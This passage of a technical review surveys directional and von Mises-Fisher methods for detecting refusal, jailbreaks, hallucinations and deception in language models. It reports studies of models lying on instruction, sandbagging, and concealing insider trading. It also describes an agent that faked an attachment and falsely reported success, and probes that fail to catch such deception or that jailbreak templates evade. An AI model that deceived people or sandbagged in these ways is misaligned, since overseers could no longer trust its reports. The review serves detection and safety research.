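where r₁ to rₖ are fixed directions and the weights are zero or more. With two directions at right angles, the cone is a quarter of a plane. The claim is that every direction in the cone affects refusal, including the mixtures.

The evidence for a refusal cone comes from intervening on directions that were found by their effect on refusal, not by subtracting class averages. It therefore doesn't need a null distribution for the angles between directions. If two perpendicular directions both control refusal, sampling error in a class average can't explain why they differ.

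Perpendicular directions may not have independent effects. Later layers combine them nonlinearly, so removing one can change how the model uses another. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that stay unaffected by interventions on the others, a stricter requirement than being perpendicular.

A mean direction would also describe a cone incompletely. If different prompts rely on different parts of the cone, their mean lies inside it and can still control refusal, but R̄ will be low. Fitting a single vMF distribution doesn't distinguish this from random noise around one direction.

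### Textual and physical jailbreaks

An instruction to a household robot, such as "microwave an egg", can sound harmless but be dangerous. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, call this a physical jailbreak, and call an instruction with openly harmful wording a textual jailbreak. They used 300 safe instructions, 113 textual jailbreaks and 187 physical ones, and trained a linear probe to separate each kind of jailbreak from the safe instructions. In Qwen2.5-3B, the two probes' directions were 76.3° apart.

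To build a suitable null distribution for this angle, they shuffled the 300 unsafe instructions into random groups of 113 and 187, trained two probes in the same way and measured the angle between them. Over 200 shuffles, the angle averaged 60.4°, with a standard deviation of 1.6°, and never reached 76.3°. Even two probes for the same distinction were therefore about 60° apart, and without this test the whole 76.3° might have looked like a difference between two kinds of danger. They report p < 0.0001, but 200 shuffles can't give a permutation p-value below 1/201, or about 0.005.

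The same paper reports angles between difference-in-means directions, from 49° in the 3B model to 68° in the 32B model, but gives no null for any of them. It also has no random-split test for the larger models, whose probes were 72–74° apart.

The random splits rule out chance as the explanation for the larger angle, but vocabulary could still explain it. Unsafe instructions counted as textual under a rule based on 25 keywords, including "drop" and "break". The two groups therefore differ in vocabulary by design, and almost any split by keyword might give a larger angle than a random one. A stricter null would split the unsafe instructions by words unrelated to danger, such as the names of rooms.

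The probes behaved differently on new data. The one trained on textual jailbreaks detected 89% of textual jailbreaks but only 20% of physical ones, while the one trained on physical jailbreaks detected 77% of physical and 68% of textual ones. Combining the two directions reduced errors only slightly, from 163 and 159 of the 600 instructions with each direction alone to 148. No intervention tested whether the model uses either direction.

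## Have directional models detected false or deceptive answers?

Directional models have detected false answers with some success. The clearest example, the Truthfulness Separator Vector, reached an AUROC of 0.842 on a set of trick questions, but most of that performance comes from a vector it adds inside the model and little from the von Mises-Fisher (vMF) distribution. Deception is a separate problem because a model can say something false without intending to mislead. Researchers have mainly used ordinary linear probes to detect deception, and these probes do very well in some settings and no better than guessing in others.

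### Errors, lies and strategic deception

Suppose a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. If it has learned the wrong fact, the answer is an error, which researchers call a hallucination. If it represents Canberra as the capital but still answers Sydney, the answer is a lie. Strategic deception means misleading someone to achieve a goal. A sales agent can do this without stating anything false, by leaving out a product's defects.

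*Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B's activations for correct answers, wrong answers to honest prompts (hallucinations), and wrong answers to prompts that told the model to lie. On a plot of the first two principal components, the three groups separated, more clearly in deeper layers. Hallucinations were generally closer to correct answers than lies were. This fits the idea that the model represents lying differently from being wrong. However, only the lies came from prompts with an instruction to lie, so their separation from the other two groups could reflect the instruction.

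Huan and colleagues also intervened on the model, using questions that it nearly always answered correctly when asked directly and falsely when told to lie. They switched off the attention heads (parallel units within each attention layer) whose removal reduced lying most. With 12 of the 1,024 heads off, false answers fell to the ordinary hallucination rate. Lying on instruction therefore depends on parts of the model that it doesn't need for answering correctly. Those heads may only pass on the instruction to lie, in which case they would be useless for catching a model that lies unprompted.

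A third experiment went beyond explicit instructions by having the model play a salesperson talking to a buyer over three rounds. Huan and colleagues had already found an honesty direction from 200 pairs of prompts that asked for truthful and untruthful statements. Adding this direction gave better combinations of honesty and sales than rewriting the salesperson's personality. So a direction learned from explicit lies also affects goal-driven ones, but the experiment tested steering rather than detection.

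Agents that use tools can also fail honestly. In one AgentDecept task, Zhang and colleagues asked agents to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent reported the problem. Another created a text file, gave it the original file name, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher for task completion. Zhang and colleagues label only the second report as deceptive, because it contradicts the record of what the agent saw and did, but they don't claim to know the agent's intent.

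### How the Truthfulness Separator Vector works

Park and colleagues designed the Truthfulness Separator Vector to detect hallucinations, not lies. It estimates whether a model's answers to factual questions are true. For TruthfulQA, they trained it on 32 labelled answers and roughly 500 unlabelled ones, without changing the model's weights.

1. Run a question and its answer through the model. At one early or middle layer, add λv to the activation at every token. The vector v starts out random, and λ, set to 5, controls its strength.
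2. Let the remaining layers run as usual. Take the last token's activation at the final layer and scale it to length 1. Call the result r.
3. Compare r with two prototypes, which are unit vectors μ_T for true answers and μ_H for hallucinated ones. Each prototype is the mean direction of a vMF distribution, and both distributions have the same κ.
4. Adjust v to make the correct labels more probable, and move each prototype slightly towards the average r of its class. Repeat for 20 passes through the labelled answers.
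5. Assign provisional labels to the unlabelled answers and add the 128 most confident ones to the training set.
6. Train for another 20 passes on the larger set.

If both classes are equally common, the vMF model gives the probability that an answer is true as

p(true) = exp(κ μ_T·r) / [exp(κ μ_T·r) + exp(κ μ_H·r)]

This is also the final score for a new answer. With κ = 10, for example, cosines of 0.3 with the true prototype and 0.2 with the hallucinated one give a probability of 0.73.

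Step 5 uses optimal transport, a method for matching two sets of things with the smallest total penalty. Here it matches answers to prototypes, and the penalty is larger when the detector gives that prototype's label a low probability. The matching must also keep the same proportion of false answers as the labelled data. If 60% of the labelled answers are false, then 60% of the total label weight on the unlabelled answers must go to the hallucinated class. This prevents the detector from giving nearly every answer the same label.

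About 95% of the 128 labels that Park and colleagues added for TruthfulQA were correct. The exact proportion of true and false answers they assumed made little difference; assuming equal numbers lowered AUROC only from 0.842 to 0.832.

### How well it detected false answers

With 32 labelled answers, the detector had an AUROC of 0.842 on TruthfulQA in Llama-3.1-8B. Labelling all the training answers raised this to 0.855. A small neural network that Park and colleagues trained on unmodified activations, using all the labels, reached 0.782. Perplexity, which requires no training, reached 0.714.

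The method needed more than 32 labelled examples. Park and colleagues used another 100 question-answer pairs as validation data, to choose the layer for v and to tune settings such as κ. The test set had only about 200 questions. If half the answers were true, an AUROC of 0.842 would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.05. The paper reports a margin of 0.002, but this covers only the variation between three random seeds.

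The result also depends on how answers are labelled as true. In the main tests, an answer counted as true if BLEURT, a model that measures similarity between texts, rated it close enough to a reference answer. When GPT-4o labelled the answers instead, the detector's AUROC on TruthfulQA fell from 0.842 to 0.751 for Llama but hardly changed for Qwen-2.5-7B. On science questions, AUROC fell for Llama and rose for Qwen. The detector still beat the four other methods in this comparison.

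The vectors transferred well between question sets. A vector trained on TruthfulQA had an AUROC of 0.798 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.840 for a vector trained on TriviaQA. But both sets ask for short factual answers, so the change of setting is modest.

Park and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The table gives AUROC in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Version | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ Open |
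|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes only | 0.522 | 0.508 | 0.541 | 0.508 |
| Prototypes and unlabelled answers | 0.520 | 0.502 | 0.571 | 0.521 |
| Prototypes and learned vector | 0.809 | 0.808 | 0.820 | 0.712 |
| Full method | 0.842 | 0.840 | 0.858 | 0.761 |

### What does the vMF part contribute?

The vMF prototypes detect almost nothing until the learned vector has changed the activations. The final score is effectively just the output of a linear probe on activations scaled to unit length.

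The vector helps because it is added early in the model. Adding it just before the final measurement would shift every activation by the same amount and leave the differences between them unchanged. For TruthfulQA, Park and colleagues added it at layer 9 of Llama's 32, leaving more than 20 layers to process the shifted activations. Those layers are nonlinear, so the same shift can affect true and false answers differently. Consistent with this, the vector worked best when added at around layers 4 to 10 and less well at later ones.

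One experiment kept the vMF prototypes and training procedure but replaced the vector with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding small trainable matrices to its weights. AUROC was 0.836 on TruthfulQA and 0.820 on TriviaQA, only slightly below the vector's results, so reshaping the activations with LoRA works nearly as well. No ablation kept the vector and replaced the prototypes with an ordinary linear classifier, so there is no evidence that the vMF form improves on logistic regression.

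The small neural network scored 0.782 using unmodified activations, so they contain some information about truth even though prototypes alone scored near chance. Prototypes from 32 answers are a crude detector, and differences in topic could easily obscure the difference between true and false answers. The vector may help partly by compensating for this.

### The same recipe for machine-written text

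Steer-to-Detect applies the same construction to telling human writing from machine writing, a task unrelated to truth. Liang and Li use 512 pairs of texts to learn a vector and two vMF mean directions that separate the two kinds of writing. The activations come from an open "observer" model that reads each text and need not be the model that wrote it.

The detector performed well on text from unfamiliar models. After training on text from GPT-3.5-Turbo, it caught 83% of Claude-Instant's texts at a 1% false positive rate, with an AUROC of 0.983. In a separate test, paraphrasing the machine-written text to polish it cut the detection rate from 97% to 24%. Detection also depended heavily on the observer model. At the same false positive rate, the average detection rate was 99% with Llama-3.1-8B, 31% with Mistral-7B and 19% with Gemma-2-9B.

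Liang and Li measured how the vector changes the final activations. On average, it moved the activations of human texts by −1.67 and those of machine texts by +0.39 along the line between the two class means. Later layers therefore turned one fixed vector into different movements for the two classes, as required by the explanation for Park and colleagues' results.

They also ran a comparison that is missing from the work on truthfulness. They trained logistic regression on the observer's activations without the learned vector and tested both methods on documents that newer models, such as GPT-5.4, had revised. When the test texts came from a model not used in training, the results were close:

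| Share of sentences revised | Logistic regression, AUROC | Steer-to-Detect, AUROC | Logistic regression, TPR at 1% FPR | Steer-to-Detect, TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50% | 0.87 | 0.90 | 34% | 38% |
| About 75% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 71% | 71% |
| About 100% | 0.96 | 0.97 | 79% | 81% |

A standard classifier recovered most of the performance without the vector or the vMF model. Liang and Li acknowledge that the comparison doesn't separate the vector's effect from the classifier's.

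The method seems general enough to learn many kinds of binary label. This is useful, but it also means the method could learn length or hedging instead of truthfulness if true answers in the training data tended to be longer or more hedged than false ones.

### A geometric taxonomy of hallucinations

This kind of shortcut is a central concern of Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*. The paper doesn't use a language model's activations. It uses sentence encoders, which are separate models that turn a whole text into one vector and place related texts in similar directions. It distinguishes three types of hallucination:

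- An unfaithful answer ignores the source document it should rely on and stays closer to the question.
- A confabulation invents content that lies outside the region of reasonable answers to the question.
- A factual error within the frame has the same vocabulary and form as the correct answer, such as "Sydney" for "Canberra".

For the first type, the score is the answer's angle to the question divided by its angle to the source. On 10,000 pairs from HaluEval, a set of false answers written by ChatGPT, this ratio averaged an AUROC of 0.805 across five encoders. Plain cosine similarity between question and answer did much better, at 0.941. Marín argues that the ratio is still useful because it indicates whether an answer drew on the source.

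To detect confabulations, Marín subtracts the question's vector from the answer's and scales the difference to length 1. The score is the cosine between this difference and the mean direction for verified question-answer pairs. Marín calls that direction a von Mises-Fisher mean but doesn't use κ or a density, so the method is cosine similarity to an average.

In the most informative control, the false answers came from a person without expert knowledge, who answered 212 questions from memory. Marín matched the lengths of these answers to correct ones. In four encoders, the correct answer was closer to the question than the false one in 69–78% of pairs, compared with 88–97% for HaluEval. Success on HaluEval may therefore be weak evidence that a method detects hallucinations elsewhere.

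Marín suspects that text written under an instruction to be false carries traces of that instruction. The paper's data don't fully support this. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote deliberately false answers to the same 212 questions, the figure was 73–76%, about the same as for the human answers. Something more specific to HaluEval is a more likely cause. The human answers also came from a single person, so they may not represent human errors in general.

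Marín predicted that angles could not detect errors within the frame, and tested this on the true and false answers supplied with TruthfulQA. The score had an AUROC of 0.579 when the mean direction included the true answers being tested, and 0.535 when it was computed from other answers. Marín attributes the drop to leakage, which is plausible because each answer included in the mean shifts it towards that answer. However, the 95% interval for the 0.535 result is 0.473 to 0.600, which includes 0.579.

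Logistic regression on the same encoder's vectors reached 0.731, which seems to contradict the prediction. Marín attributes this to true answers in TruthfulQA being longer and more hedged. Testing this explanation would require true and false answers matched in length and tone. The prediction is also partly circular, since the taxonomy defines this third type by its position among reasonable answers in the encoder's space.

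Park and colleagues used a model's activations to test answers that the same model had generated, so their score of 0.842 on TruthfulQA doesn't conflict with these results.

### Linear probes for strategic deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn gave a model simple factual statements along with an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. They trained a linear probe on the model's activations to tell the two instructions apart, then tested it on more realistic deception, such as sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and concealing insider trading. According to Huan and colleagues' summary, the probe's AUROC was 0.96 to 0.999, and it caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate.

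Later tests have been much less encouraging. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) trained the same kind of probe on Gemma-2-9B and tested it on ten datasets. It left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe would learn from the instruction and not from whether the statement was true. The average AUROC was 0.689.

The table shows five of the datasets. Three come from MASK, a benchmark that separates lies from errors by using one prompt to find out what a model believes and another to pressure it into lying. The last column gives the best result from several more specific instructions, such as ones about concealment or lying under pressure.

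| Dataset | Default instruction | Best specific instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on known facts | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The last column overstates performance because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best instruction for each dataset by its score on that dataset. Choosing a single instruction with separate validation data raised the average only to 0.721. In a sweep of 2,000 probes, the wording of the instruction accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the choice among three layers accounted for 2.7%. The instruction's share was almost the same in Llama-3.3-70B.

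New types of deception can't fully explain the drop, since both studies tested sandbagging. Differences in the models and the exact examples probably contributed too.

Probes trained directly on each dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. A linear direction can therefore separate deceptive from honest responses almost perfectly within one dataset, but some of these directions may reflect how the dataset was built, as happened with the full stops in AdvBench.

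Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, studied why probes fail to transfer. They trained a probe on role-play scenarios in Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC was 0.874 when a model confirmed a lie about insider trading, 0.706 when it wrote a misleading report about the trade and 0.606 for sandbagging. Probes trained on those settings scored between 0.869 and 0.950, even when limited to the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations. Those components therefore contained the information needed to detect deception in the other settings, but the role-play probe used the wrong direction.

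Yoo and Skapars then used the labels from each setting to search for a better set of components, and found 7 to 15 that were enough for a probe trained on role-play to transfer well. AUROC rose to 0.929 for the misleading report and 0.832 for sandbagging. Such a search is impossible for a type of deception without labelled examples, so they also asked a language model to describe each component and judge whether it would generalise. Keeping the 19 top-rated components raised AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 for the misleading report but only from 0.606 to 0.662 for sandbagging.

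Their result is also evidence against keeping only the components with the most variance, which worked on the easiest setting but performed poorly on the other two.

Zhang and colleagues replayed each agent's transcript through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and probed that model's activations for signs that the agent had made false claims. This approach works for agents whose activations are unavailable, but it can't reveal what the agent itself represented. The probe may detect that a report conflicts with earlier tool outputs, a conflict the agent could have overlooked.

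### Why a probe can score below chance

The AUROC of 0.374 on MASK is worse than guessing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a score like this can have a simpler cause than a hidden or reversed representation of the truth when the model lies.

In Jayabahu's experiment, the prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell the true bit to an ally and the opposite to a rival. Jayabahu trained a probe on conversations with allies to read the true bit. In those conversations, the true bit is also the answer the model is supposed to give, so the probe could have learned either one. With rivals, the two are opposites, so a probe that learned the intended answer will rank those conversations in reverse.

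In a Gemma-2-9B model that Jayabahu had rewarded for deceiving rivals, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained information about truth. In four such reward-trained models, the two probes' directions were 54–58° apart, so the second was not simply the first with its sign reversed.

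Reversing the sign would also not help in practice. It would correct the scores for rivals but make them wrong for allies, so the user would have to know in advance when the model was deceiving someone.

Retraining a probe for every condition can be misleading in a similar way. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with 14 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals. Probes retrained on each version had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000. The low scores made it look as if some wordings had reversed the model's representation of the truth, but one fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14 versions.

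The experiment is limited because the prompt states the bit outright, so a probe could be detecting a stored copy of the prompt. The probe trained on both kinds of conversation also had about twice as many examples. The explanation may not apply to the 0.374 on MASK, because Natarajan and colleagues trained their probe with both honest and deceptive instructions.

### Would a vMF model help with deception?

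None of these deception detectors fits a vMF distribution or measures concentration. Fitting one vMF to honest responses and another to deceptive ones would only give another linear probe. It would not fix the transfer failures, because scaling a direction to length 1 does not stop it from reflecting role-play. Researchers could test this directly, with little compute, by calculating the two mean directions from Natarajan and colleagues' training data and comparing them with logistic regression on the same ten datasets.

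A learned vector like Park and colleagues' is more promising, since adding it raised AUROC by 0.20 to 0.30 for false answers, but it would still need labelled examples of deception. The main risk is that it would overfit to one dataset even more than a linear probe does, so a fair test would train it on one kind of deception and score it on others.

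## Does the spread of a group of vectors carry a safety signal?

A single vector has no spread, so the mean resultant length (R̄) and the concentration (κ) can only add information about groups. The relevant groups are several answers to one question, the tokens of one text, and many prompts of one class. The spread of the first two can be used for live detection, because each new question or text provides its own group. The spread of a class of prompts usually only describes a dataset, although a provider could measure it across, for example, the last 50 prompts from one account.

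Spread among sampled answers is a modest sign that an answer is wrong, and this is the best-supported finding. The evidence that harmful prompts cluster more tightly than safe ones is much weaker.

### Ten answers to one question

If a model knows a fact, its answers should agree when a user asks the same question several times. Chattopadhyay, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Concentration Uncertainty*, measure this agreement with a von Mises-Fisher (vMF) distribution:

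1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Turn each answer into a vector with a separate embedding model, and scale it to length 1.
3. Fit a vMF to the ten vectors by maximum likelihood.
4. Use 1/κ as the uncertainty score, so that widely spread answers score high.

The vectors come from an external text encoder, not from the activations of the model that wrote the answers. The method therefore works on closed models, but it can only detect disagreement that is visible in the text.

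Their only baseline was semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023. It uses a language inference model to group answers by meaning, then measures how evenly the answers are divided among the groups. The tests used 300 questions from each of three text datasets and 150 image questions from ScienceQA. The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong answers from correct ones.

| Dataset | Model | 1/κ | Semantic entropy |
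|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama-2-7B | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| TriviaQA | Falcon-7B | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| SQuAD | Llama-2-7B | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| SQuAD | Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| SQuAD | Falcon-7B | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| NQ-Open | Llama-2-7B | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| NQ-Open | Mistral-7B | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| NQ-Open | Falcon-7B | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| ScienceQA | Gemma-3-4B | 0.56 | 0.52 |
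| ScienceQA | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.67 | 0.51 |

Semantic entropy did better in six of the nine text comparisons, averaging 0.69 against 0.66. The margins of error are 0.06 to 0.11, so most of the individual differences could be due to chance. The labels are also rough, because an answer counted as correct if its word overlap with the reference exceeded a low threshold. "The Battle of Agincourt" would pass when the reference was "the Battle of Hastings".

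Chattopadhyay and colleagues emphasise the image questions, where 1/κ did better with both models. But they used the same encoder, CLIP, to embed the answers and to decide whether the first answer was correct. A quirk in CLIP's embeddings could therefore affect both 1/κ and the correctness labels, which could give 1/κ an advantage over semantic entropy.

### Does κ matter here?

Fitting κ does not change the AUROC, because with ten answers per question and one encoder, κ, R̄ and the average cosine between answers all rank questions in the same order.

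Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Distance Is All You Need*, tested an equivalent score, called "EigenEmbed", as a baseline. It is the average squared distance of the unit vectors from their centre, which they prove equals 1 − R̄². Across four models and four sets of science and arithmetic questions, its AUROC averaged 0.776, compared with 0.697 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy did better on the text questions above, so the better method seems to depend on the questions and the encoder.

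Their own score adds up the distances from the centre along each coordinate, without squaring them. They argue that R̄ loses sensitivity when answers form opposite clusters, because it is already close to zero. The new score averaged 0.789, or 0.797 when they gave more weight to answers to which the model assigned higher probability. These are small gains over 0.776, perhaps because answers to the same question rarely point in opposite directions.

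Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, give a reason to expect this. They changed only the key fact in correct answers and compared the original and altered versions with an external encoder. The average cosine similarity was 0.91, even though the two versions contradicted each other.

Such high cosines can make R̄ higher for contradictory answers than for consistent ones. Suppose a model answers "The capital is Paris" five times and "The capital is Madrid" five times. If the two sentences have a cosine of 0.91, R̄ is 0.977. If the model instead gives ten differently worded answers that all name Paris, with an average cosine of 0.90 between them, R̄ is 0.954. In 1,024 dimensions, κ is about 22,200 for the contradictory answers and 10,800 for the consistent ones, so the detector would flag the question with consistent answers.

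Hoche and colleagues used sets of correct and incorrect answers to the same question to train an encoder that places answers close together only when they give the same fact. When they used this encoder in seven versions of existing methods, on 18 combinations of model and dataset, AUROC rose in 120 of 126 comparisons. For a score based on how the answers' cosines are distributed, the average AUROC rose from 0.679 to 0.759. That is a much larger gain than Nguyen and colleagues got from changing the measure of spread.

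An encoder also speeds up comparisons. Hoche and colleagues needed about 0.03 seconds per question to compare 20 answers with an encoder, and more than a second with a language inference model. Neither figure includes the time spent generating the answers, which is the slowest step in a live detector of this kind.

Newer work has extended the approach but has not settled on one measure. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) tested two measures of answer spread on models that handle text, images and audio. Both had an AUROC of about 0.67, and both worked on audio questions, where counting matching answers was worse than guessing. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) clusters the answers by distance, then computes entropy over the clusters, which avoids summarising several clusters with one centre.

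### Spread in the model's own activations

So far, the spread of a model's activations has been a worse signal of uncertainty than the spread of external embeddings of its text. In the 12 combinations where Nguyen and colleagues tested both, activations had an average AUROC of 0.636 and external embeddings had 0.782. Hoche and colleagues found a smaller gap in the same direction, 0.637 against 0.679, and attribute it to shared wording at the end of answers. For example, "Paris is the capital" and "Madrid is the capital" end in the same words, and such pairs had an average cosine of 0.87 in the model's activations.

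*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested two activation-based scores on Llama-3.3-70B. INSIDE, an earlier method based on the covariance of activations across answers, had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.59 on six datasets. The other score came from a trained classifier that took as input the variance of each coordinate over ten answers. Its AUROC was 0.82 on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields, but only 0.27 on TruthfulQA. Its result on RAGTruth is unclear because the results table lists 0.78, while the text gives a range of 0.43 to 0.57 for all methods.

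Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute the 0.27 to models repeating popular myths confidently, which makes the false answers vary little. A flaw in the data split could also explain it. TruthfulQA supplies a true and a false answer to each question. If one answer was in the training set and the other in the test set, and the sampled answers depended mainly on the question, the classifier would have learned the opposite label from a nearly identical training input.

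Any method that relies on disagreement can miss a falsehood that a model repeats every time, whether the model has learned the falsehood or is lying. None of these experiments tested deception, but a model that lies consistently would have a high κ.

### The tokens of one text

Measuring spread across tokens needs no extra sampling, because the model already computes an activation for each token. Yusupov and colleagues found higher R̄ in later layers in a study of film reviews. They attribute the trend to attention, which mixes information between tokens in each layer and makes their activations increasingly alike.

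Their study describes this process but does not test it as a detector. They leave open whether the process makes models easier to attack or more likely to hallucinate. They acknowledge that some of their measures may be affected by how the reviews were rewritten. The models predicted the rewritten versions less well, with perplexities of 17.8 and 19.2 in Llama-3 8B, compared with 15.9 for the originals.

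*D²HScore* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) detects hallucinations from the spread of an answer's token activations. At each layer, it averages the activations and computes the tokens' mean distance from that average. Averaging these distances over layers gives one dispersion score. A low score suggests hallucination, whereas across sampled answers a high spread does. Ding and colleagues reason that a faithful answer adds new information with each token, while a hallucinated one stays uniform.

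On English reading comprehension questions, the dispersion score alone had these AUROCs, with the entropy of the model's next-token predictions for comparison:

| Model | Dispersion | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.643 | 0.435 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.583 | 0.461 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.766 | 0.644 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama-8B | 0.961 | 0.933 |

Adding a second score, for how far activations move between layers, raised these figures by 0.02 to 0.08.

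The highest result, on the DeepSeek model, may come from detecting unfinished or repetitive answers rather than hallucinations. Ding and colleagues cut answers off at 1,024 tokens and counted any answer that did not match the reference as a hallucination. The DeepSeek model reasons at length before answering, so it could have run out of tokens on some questions. A model stuck in a loop would also produce similar tokens and no correct answer. Detecting such answers would also explain why simple entropy did so well on this model. A baseline that used only answer length would help test this explanation.

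The dispersion score also mixes direction with length, because it uses activations without normalizing them. Longer activations count for more, and so do layers with longer activations. Replacing the score with R̄ would show how much of the signal is directional.

### Unsafe evidence before the last token

A jailbreak often wraps a harmful request in a long role-play or a set of instructions. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, trained probes on the last token of plain harmful and benign prompts in three models. The probes caught about 95% of new harmful requests. When Doda put the same requests inside jailbreak templates, the probes caught 72% in Llama-3.1-8B, 87% in Mistral-7B and 64% in OLMo3-7B.

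Doda then ran the same probes on earlier tokens. In 279 of the missed jailbreaks, Doda could still find the original request word for word, and the probes flagged it every time. But they also flagged at least one token in every harmless XSTest prompt. Taking the highest score over all tokens therefore had a false positive rate of 100%, although it caught every jailbreak.

A model of the whole sequence worked better. Doda compressed each token's activation to 64 principal components and fitted two hidden Markov models, one to harmful prompts and one to benign ones. Such a model treats a text as moving between a few hidden states, here two, each with its own typical activations. The score compares how well the two models fit the new prompt:

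| Model | Jailbreaks caught, last-token probe | Jailbreaks caught, sequence model | XSTest false alarms, last-token probe | XSTest false alarms, sequence model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72% | 98% | 23% | 10% |
| Mistral-7B | 87% | 97% | 33% | 15% |
| OLMo3-7B | 64% | 97% | 36% | 6% |

Doda presents this as a diagnostic, not a finished detector. XSTest consists of short questions, so the false alarm rates may not hold for long, harmless role-play prompts. The sequence model might also be reacting to the templates themselves. Doda leaves tests on jailbreaks of controlled length to future work.

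R̄ would probably miss a harmful request that takes up a small part of a long prompt. Suppose the request makes up a tenth of the tokens, which have an average cosine of 0.4 with the rest of the prompt, while all other pairs of tokens average 0.5. R̄ is then 0.69, compared with 0.71 if all pairs averaged 0.5, and a harmless change of subject could lower it as much. R̄ also doesn't depend on the order of the tokens. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) argues that order matters for detecting jailbreaks, and tracks how the model's uncertainty about the next token rises or falls through a prompt. Doda's model does use spread, since each hidden state has its own variances, but the results don't separate the effect of spread from that of the average activations.

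Whether evidence is spread over many tokens also depends on the layer. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) used token embeddings, the vectors that enter a model's first layer. A classifier using their average separated 100 harmful from 100 benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.718 for the last token alone. Each embedding represents only its own token, so the average is roughly a list of the words in the prompt.

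The last token can give a better signal than the average over all tokens once attention has gathered information from earlier tokens into it. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, it scored about two to three points higher in three models on F1, which combines precision with the share of harmful prompts caught. Adding 200 harmless tokens to the end of jailbreak prompts lowered the last token's score from 86.3 to 81.5.

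### Two classes with the same mean direction

For whole classes of prompts, the case for measuring spread is strongest when the classes differ in nothing else. Suppose a researcher has 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, with unit activations in 4,096 dimensions. Both classes follow vMF distributions with the same mean direction μ, but κ is 1,092 for the harmful prompts and 964 for the harmless ones. The researcher knows none of this. These are the typical results of four comparisons:

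| Comparison | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Angle between the two sample mean directions | 31° |
| Difference-in-means direction, tested on new prompts | AUROC of 0.59 |
| Mean pairwise cosine, harmful and harmless | 0.0625 and 0.0500 |
| Cosine with the mean direction of all 200 prompts, tested on new prompts | AUROC of 0.89 |

Two samples from the same class would be 30–33° apart, so the 31° angle is not evidence that the mean directions differ. A test for equal mean directions should therefore find no difference.

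The difference-in-means direction does slightly better than guessing. The true average vectors are 0.250μ and 0.224μ, so they differ by 0.026 along μ. But sampling error adds a component of about 0.137 perpendicular to μ, so the estimated direction is 79° from μ.

The mean pairwise cosines differ by 0.0125, about 12 times the standard error of the difference, so any reasonable test of equal concentration would detect it. The researcher then knows to use cosine similarity with the shared mean direction, which separates the classes well, as in the earlier example with these two concentrations.

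### Are harmful prompts more alike than safe ones?

Real classes also differ in topic, template and length, any of which can change their spread. For instance, LatentBiopsy's harmful cluster may be narrow largely because every harmful prompt ends with a full stop.

Suppose the squared length of each activation has four parts: 40% is an offset that all prompts share, 15% depends on the template, 15% on the topic, and 30% is unique to the prompt. If these parts are at right angles, the cosine between two prompts is the sum of the parts they share. Now compare a harmful set with one template and five topics to a safe set with 20 templates and 50 topics, all equally common. The average cosine is

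- harmful: 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.15/5 = 0.58
- safe: 0.40 + 0.15/20 + 0.15/50 = 0.41

In 4,096 dimensions, κ is about 7,400 for the harmful prompts and 4,450 for the safe ones, although the calculation doesn't use harmfulness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang and colleagues found shared phrasing and trigger words in harmful datasets, which would also make κ higher for harmful prompts.

Prompt length affects the measured spread when researchers average over tokens. Suppose half of each token vector's squared norm comes from a component shared by all prompts and the other half comes from independent noise. The averages of two 10-token prompts then have a cosine of 0.91, and those of two 50-token prompts have a cosine of 0.98. Noise in real tokens is not independent, so the effect would be smaller, but the class with longer prompts would still tend to look less spread out.

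Activations from harmful prompts may also not form a single tight cluster. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) fitted a self-organising map to these activations, using a grid of reference points that adapts to the shape of the data. The prompts gathered in several local regions instead of spreading evenly. Removing several refusal-related directions from a model also reduced the variance among harmful prompts, in one case by almost a factor of four. Some of that drop is automatic, because removing a direction removes any variation along it.

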